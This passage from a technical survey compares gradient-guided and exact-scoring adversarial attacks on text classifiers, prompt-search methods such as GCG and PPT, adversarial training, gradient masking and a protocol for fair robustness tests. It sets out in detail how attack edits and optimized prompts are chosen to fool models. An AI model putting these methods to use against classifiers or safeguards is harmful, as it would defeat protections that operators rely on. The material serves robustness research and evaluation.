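Repeating this for every input number gives an approximate gradient. The Soweto sentence has 98 characters with 25 embedding numbers each, so this takes 2,450 forward passes, plus one for the original text. Scoring all 6,762 single-character swaps takes less than three times as many passes and gives the true effect of each swap, so finite differences save little here. For a 20-word text in a model with 768 numbers per embedding, finite differences would take more than 15,000 passes if each word is one token.

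Finite-difference gradient estimates also need an interface that accepts slightly altered embeddings, which a text-only service does not provide. With such a service, the smallest possible step is a whole swap, and measuring the loss before and after the swap is exact scoring.

The method fails when the attacker sees only labels, even where small steps are possible. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains that a tiny change to an image's pixels almost never changes the label, so the measured difference is zero. Its attack instead searches for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original image. That distance varies smoothly enough to guide the search, but measuring it takes several queries. Some label-only attacks on text estimate a similar gradient in the space of word embeddings. Guo and colleagues criticise this approach for using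 many queries.

### Finding prompts from samples alone

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-guided search with a method that needs only text sampled from the model. They trained small transformers on two sets of sequences of 0s and 1s. Each sequence in the first set came from flipping a coin with its own unknown bias, while in the second set the chance of each token depended on the one before it. The task was to find a prompt of 6 or 50 tokens that makes the next four tokens as desirable as possible by some measure.

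Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT) first samples 5,000 long sequences from the model without a prompt. The frequencies in each sequence suggest one rule that the model might follow. PPT then uses the stored samples, instead of running the model again, to search for a prompt that would make the most useful rules more probable.

Results against GCG were mixed. PPT did better with both six-token and 50-token prompts when the target was a pattern in which each token depended on the one before it. When the target was a balanced sequence of brackets, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one, the more exact version of PPT found the best six-token prompt in every run. But with 50 tokens, GCG's prompts produced balanced brackets 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for PPT's.

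PPT also requires a lot of computation up front. Generating 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens each takes 10 million forward passes. GCG needs at most 816 forward passes per round for 50-token prompts, so it could run about 12,000 rounds with the same number. The tester can reuse PPT's samples for every goal, so the computation per goal falls as the number of goals grows.

Neither method was necessary for six-token prompts. There are only 64 such prompts, and Baker and colleagues scored each one exactly by running the model on its 16 possible continuations, which takes at most 1,024 passes in total. PPT also relies on the model behaving as if it were choosing among simple rules. Baker and colleagues expect this to hold only loosely for real language models, and they did not test PPT on one.

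## Using and comparing the methods in training and robustness tests

Adversarial training adds altered texts to a model's training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. Because the model changes as it learns, the trainer has to keep making new altered texts, so speed matters more than in a one-off test. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on about 108,000 texts, going through them up to 25 times, which could mean 2.7 million attacks. Scoring every flip exactly, at 14,000 forward passes for each 200-character text, would take more than a year at a thousand passes a second, while computing one gradient per attack would take an hour and a half.

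To save time during adversarial training, HotFlip computes only one gradient per text and flips 20% of the characters at once, choosing the flips with the highest estimated increase in loss. It also trains classifiers on random character changes and on slightly perturbed character embeddings, then attacks every classifier with its beam search, using only flips.

| Altered training examples | Error on clean texts | HotFlip's success |
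|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Flips with the highest gradient estimates | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Random changes drawn from the same alphabet as HotFlip's flips hardly helped, so the gain came from choosing the flips well. The improvement on clean texts is about 47 of the 7,600 test texts and may be partly due to chance.

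Even after the best training, the beam-search attack succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to its being stronger than the attack they used in training. In a text as long as the Soweto sentence, the training attack makes about 20 flips from one gradient and ignores the 190 pairwise interactions between them. The beam search accounts for these interactions by computing a new gradient after each flip. It also attacks the finished classifier, while the training examples came from earlier versions of it.

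### Training on characters or on tokens

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared two attacks for use in training on SST-2: Charmer, which chooses character edits by forward passes, and TextGrad, which chooses token replacements by gradient. They trained BERT five times with each attack, using an objective that rewards correct labels on clean sentences and similar outputs on their altered versions. They then tested the classifiers with one-edit Charmer attacks and with TextFooler.

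| Training | Accuracy on clean sentences | Character attack: success | Token attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Each kind of training helped only against its own kind of edit. The rise in character-attack success after training with TextGrad is smaller than the variation between the five runs (a standard deviation of 4.87 points), so it may be due to chance.

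Success rates leave out sentences that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, so they don't reflect the accuracy lost on unattacked sentences. Of all sentences, the standard classifier classified about 33% correctly under the character attack, compared with 69% for the one trained with Charmer and 26% for the one trained with TextGrad.

The experiment does not show whether exact scores make better training examples than gradients, because the two attacks also made different edits. The test also favoured Charmer, which was used both for training and as the character attack in the test, while the classifier trained with TextGrad was tested on a token attack it had not trained on.

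### Separating the scoring from the edits

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, held the scoring fixed and changed the edits. Both of their attacks rank words by gradient size and use the same search and the same checks on meaning. One takes substitutes from a space of word vectors built to keep synonyms close, and the other takes them from BERT's own predictions for a masked word. These are the results for BERT on SNLI:

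| Training | Success with word-vector substitutes | Success with BERT's substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| On word-vector substitutes | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| On BERT's substitutes | 47.2% | 37.1% |

This pattern is nearly the same as in the Charmer experiment, but here the scoring cannot be the cause. The separation was weaker on IMDB reviews, where training on word-vector substitutes also cut the other attack's success rate from 76.6% to 61.7%.

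In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) varied the scoring while keeping the edits the same. They trained the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on one-character edits. Their training attack, LEAF, is a faster version of Charmer that tests up to 50 random positions, then up to 50 random characters at the best position. When LEAF tests only one position and one character, the edit is random.

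Training on random edits raised accuracy on AG News under attack by 9.9 percentage points, and training on edits chosen from 50 candidates at each step raised it by 18.7. About half of the benefit therefore came from training on the right kind of edit, without any scoring. Random changes helped HotFlip's classifier much less, but the attack on that classifier could change many characters, while the attack on CLIP could make only one edit.

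In a test on a smaller CLIP model, training with Charmer, which scores edits more thoroughly than LEAF, gave only slightly higher accuracy under attack (60.2% versus 59.8%). Attacking a batch of 128 texts took 118 seconds with Charmer and 3.2 seconds with LEAF. None of these experiments trains one model on gradient-chosen edits and another on exactly scored edits from the same candidates, so they don't show which scoring method makes better training examples.

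Gradients can save time even when forward passes choose the final edit. Yoo and Qi needed 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews with TextFooler. Ranking the words by gradient instead of by deletion cut the time to 8,760 seconds, and a smaller model for checking similarity of meaning helped cut it to 5,988. In training, they generated new adversarial examples only once per round, for a fifth of the texts, and found that attacking more texts did not make the model more robust.

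Testing a model only against the attack used in its training can exaggerate how much robustness it gained. On short film reviews, Yoo and Qi's adversarial training cut their attack's success rate from 20.9% to 13.2%, but TextFooler's only from 91.6% to 90.6%. Some of the benefit may come from more varied data. On IMDB, their attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1% when reviews translated into German and back were added to the training data, with no attack used, and to 12.7% when the model was trained on the attack's examples.

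### Reading published comparisons

HotFlip's best-known comparison is with a black-box attack that queries the classifier with random character changes. HotFlip was far more effective, which shows that guiding the choice of changes helps. This isn't evidence that gradient estimates beat exact scores, because the black-box attack never scored all the possible flips. When Ebrahimi and colleagues compared gradient estimates with exact scores, the gradient method needed one more flip on average.

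Other comparisons change the set of allowed edits as well as the search method. Yoo and colleagues point out that TextFooler's developers compared it with an earlier genetic attack even though the two attacks used different models to filter out bad substitutes. In their 2020 benchmark, Yoo and colleagues gave every search method the same substitutes and constraints. Ranking words by deleting them, or by replacing them with an unknown token, did at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 settings.

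One of their results is hard to explain. Against BERT on SNLI with HowNet substitutes, the attack succeeded 68.4% of the time when it ranked words by gradient and 82.6% when it took them in random order. Both versions keep trying words until they succeed or run out, so the order should not matter this much, and the gradient ranking may be faulty. The benchmark used only the gradient's size, so it did not test HotFlip's estimate.

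The best method also depended on the query limit, so a comparison at one limit may not hold at another. With very few queries, deletion ranking did worse than a random order because ranking the words used up most of the queries. With more queries, it did better than the random order, and at still higher limits greedy and beam searches did better than both. *BufferSearch* (2023) likewise reports its largest advantage over TextFooler at low query limits.

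The benchmark's average query counts cover only successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy texts appears to need few queries. Yoo and colleagues also attacked only 500 short film reviews, so the gradient ranking's small lead on them with HowNet substitutes amounts to 15 reviews.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, added a simple control to the benchmark. It goes through the words in random order, tries one random substitute at a time and keeps any that raise the loss, until the label changes. They ran it under the benchmark's strict rules on meaning and again without them. These are the results for BERT on short film reviews:

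| Search | Strict rules: success | Strict rules: queries | No rules: success | No rules: queries | No rules: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitutes | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy, exact scores | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam of eight, exact scores | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |

Under the strict rules, random choice did about as well as deletion ranking, probably because the searches had almost no substitutes to choose from. The rules required a substitute's word vector to be very close to the original's, and the average word had only 0.72 neighbours that close, before the other filters removed some of them. The random method also had the advantage of being able to change the same word more than once.

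Without the rules, every search succeeded on nearly all the reviews, and the searches differed mainly in how much of each review they changed. A useful benchmark needs enough candidates for the choice among them to matter and a target difficult enough that some attacks fail. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) also criticises earlier work for testing search methods on only one set of edits.

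### When the gradient hides a weakness

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because its gradient gives no useful directions. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. A classifier with two labels shows how it can happen. Let m be the true label's score minus the wrong label's score. The logarithmic loss and its slope are

J = ln(1 + e^(−m)), dJ/dm = −1/(1 + e^m).

For a text with m = 2, the slope is about −0.12. If the developer multiplies all the model's scores by 10, every text keeps its label, so the same edits fool the classifier as before. But m for this text is now 20, and the slope is about −2 billionths. Standard 16-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, because its smallest positive number is about 60 billionths. The gradient estimate is then zero for every candidate, so HotFlip chooses arbitrarily.

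A forward pass still shows when an edit changes the label, but rounding may make the exact losses of the unsuccessful candidates equal. A search of several steps could then also have no basis for choosing among them. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses the difference between the scores directly, which avoids these ties and keeps the slope from shrinking as the classifier becomes more confident.

Adversarial training may also make gradients less useful. A model trained on the flips with the highest estimates can learn to classify the altered texts correctly, or it can change so that the highest estimates fall on harmless flips. The second change would make HotFlip fail more often while leaving harmful flips in place. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their trained classifier only with HotFlip's own attack, so the fall in the attack's success rate to 69.32% could overstate the classifier's robustness.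 Exactly scoring every possible single flip in 300 texts would have been a good check, and at a thousand passes a second it would take a little over an hour.

Testing only with gradient estimates can greatly overstate robustness. On RTE, a tester who used only Charmer's rejected gradient version would have counted 27% of the sentences as robust, compared with 3% under exact scoring.

Random search is a quicker check. If 1% of the permitted edits fool the model, 300 random edits will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If random edits succeed on texts where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed edits that work. If random search also fails, harmful edits may still exist but be rare. An attacker needs only one, and 1% of the single-character swaps in the Soweto sentence is still 67 swaps.

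Exact scores can also make a model look more robust than it is if the edit set is too small. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on a defence that replaces each word with a code for a group of similar words. When Charmer had to follow most of the misspelling attack's rules and use only lowercase English letters, it succeeded on 0.96% of SST-2 sentences. Allowing other characters raised this to 98.09%, and dropping all the rules raised it to 100%.

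The same defence lowered accuracy on clean RTE pairs to 48.74%. A classifier that gives every pair the same label would be about as accurate and would never change its label under attack, so an attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy.

### A fair test

The following procedure tests whether gradient estimates help on a particular model.

1. Fix the model, texts, permitted edits, constraints and loss. Try a few settings first, and avoid any in which nearly every attack succeeds or nearly every attack fails.
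2. Set a budget in forward passes, counting each gradient as two or three. Record queries and running time separately.
3. Run a greedy search that shortlists 50 candidates by gradient and scores them exactly. This takes about 52 passes per edit.
4. Run the same search with 52 random candidates per edit and no gradient. Repeat it with several random seeds.
5. Run the search with gradient estimates alone. A greedy version takes only two passes per edit, so also try a beam of 26, which uses the same budget as the other searches.
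6. For a smaller set of texts, score every single edit exactly, whatever the budget.
7. Confirm every success by submitting the finished text to the complete system with dropout off. Check the constraints again, and ask people to label a sample.

The random shortlist is the most important control because it shows how much of the success comes from exact scoring alone. Such controls are also useful outside attacks. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), which presents a method for detecting adversarial text, compares several ways of choosing important words against random selection.

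The tester should compare the searches text by text. Suppose that, out of 500 texts, the gradient shortlist succeeds on 40 where the random one fails, and the reverse happens on 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. A split of 22 to 18 would give no reason to prefer the gradient shortlist.

Repeating the test with several query budgets and edit limits is also useful. Guo and colleagues varied the query budget in their 2026 comparison of label-only attacks. In the CLIP experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with the fast LEAF attack, then tested with the more thorough Charmer, allowing up to five edits. Without training on altered text, accuracy was close to zero at four edits. But Charmer and LEAF both find positions to edit by inserting a space, so an unrelated attack would have been a stronger test.

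Finally, the tester should record why each attack failed, because the causes have different implications:

| Cause of failure | How to recognise it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The rules left almost no candidates | Few edits pass the constraints | The test gives little information about the model |
| The budget ran out | The loss was still rising at the end | Run the attack for longer |
| The shortlist left out a good edit | Random or exhaustive scoring finds one | The text is vulnerable and the ranking is at fault |
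| The search chose a poor combination | A wider beam or joint changes succeed | The text is vulnerable and the search is at fault |
| The estimates were wrong | The chosen edits do not raise the loss as predicted | Run the rank test on this model |
| Another component undid the edit | The classifier errs alone but the full system does not | Look for edits that survive the whole system |
| No permitted edit works | Exact scoring of every candidate finds no error | The model is robust on this text, for this edit set and number of edits |

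A tester can usually establish the last cause only for a single edit. With more edits, a failed attack shows only that this search found no error within its budget.
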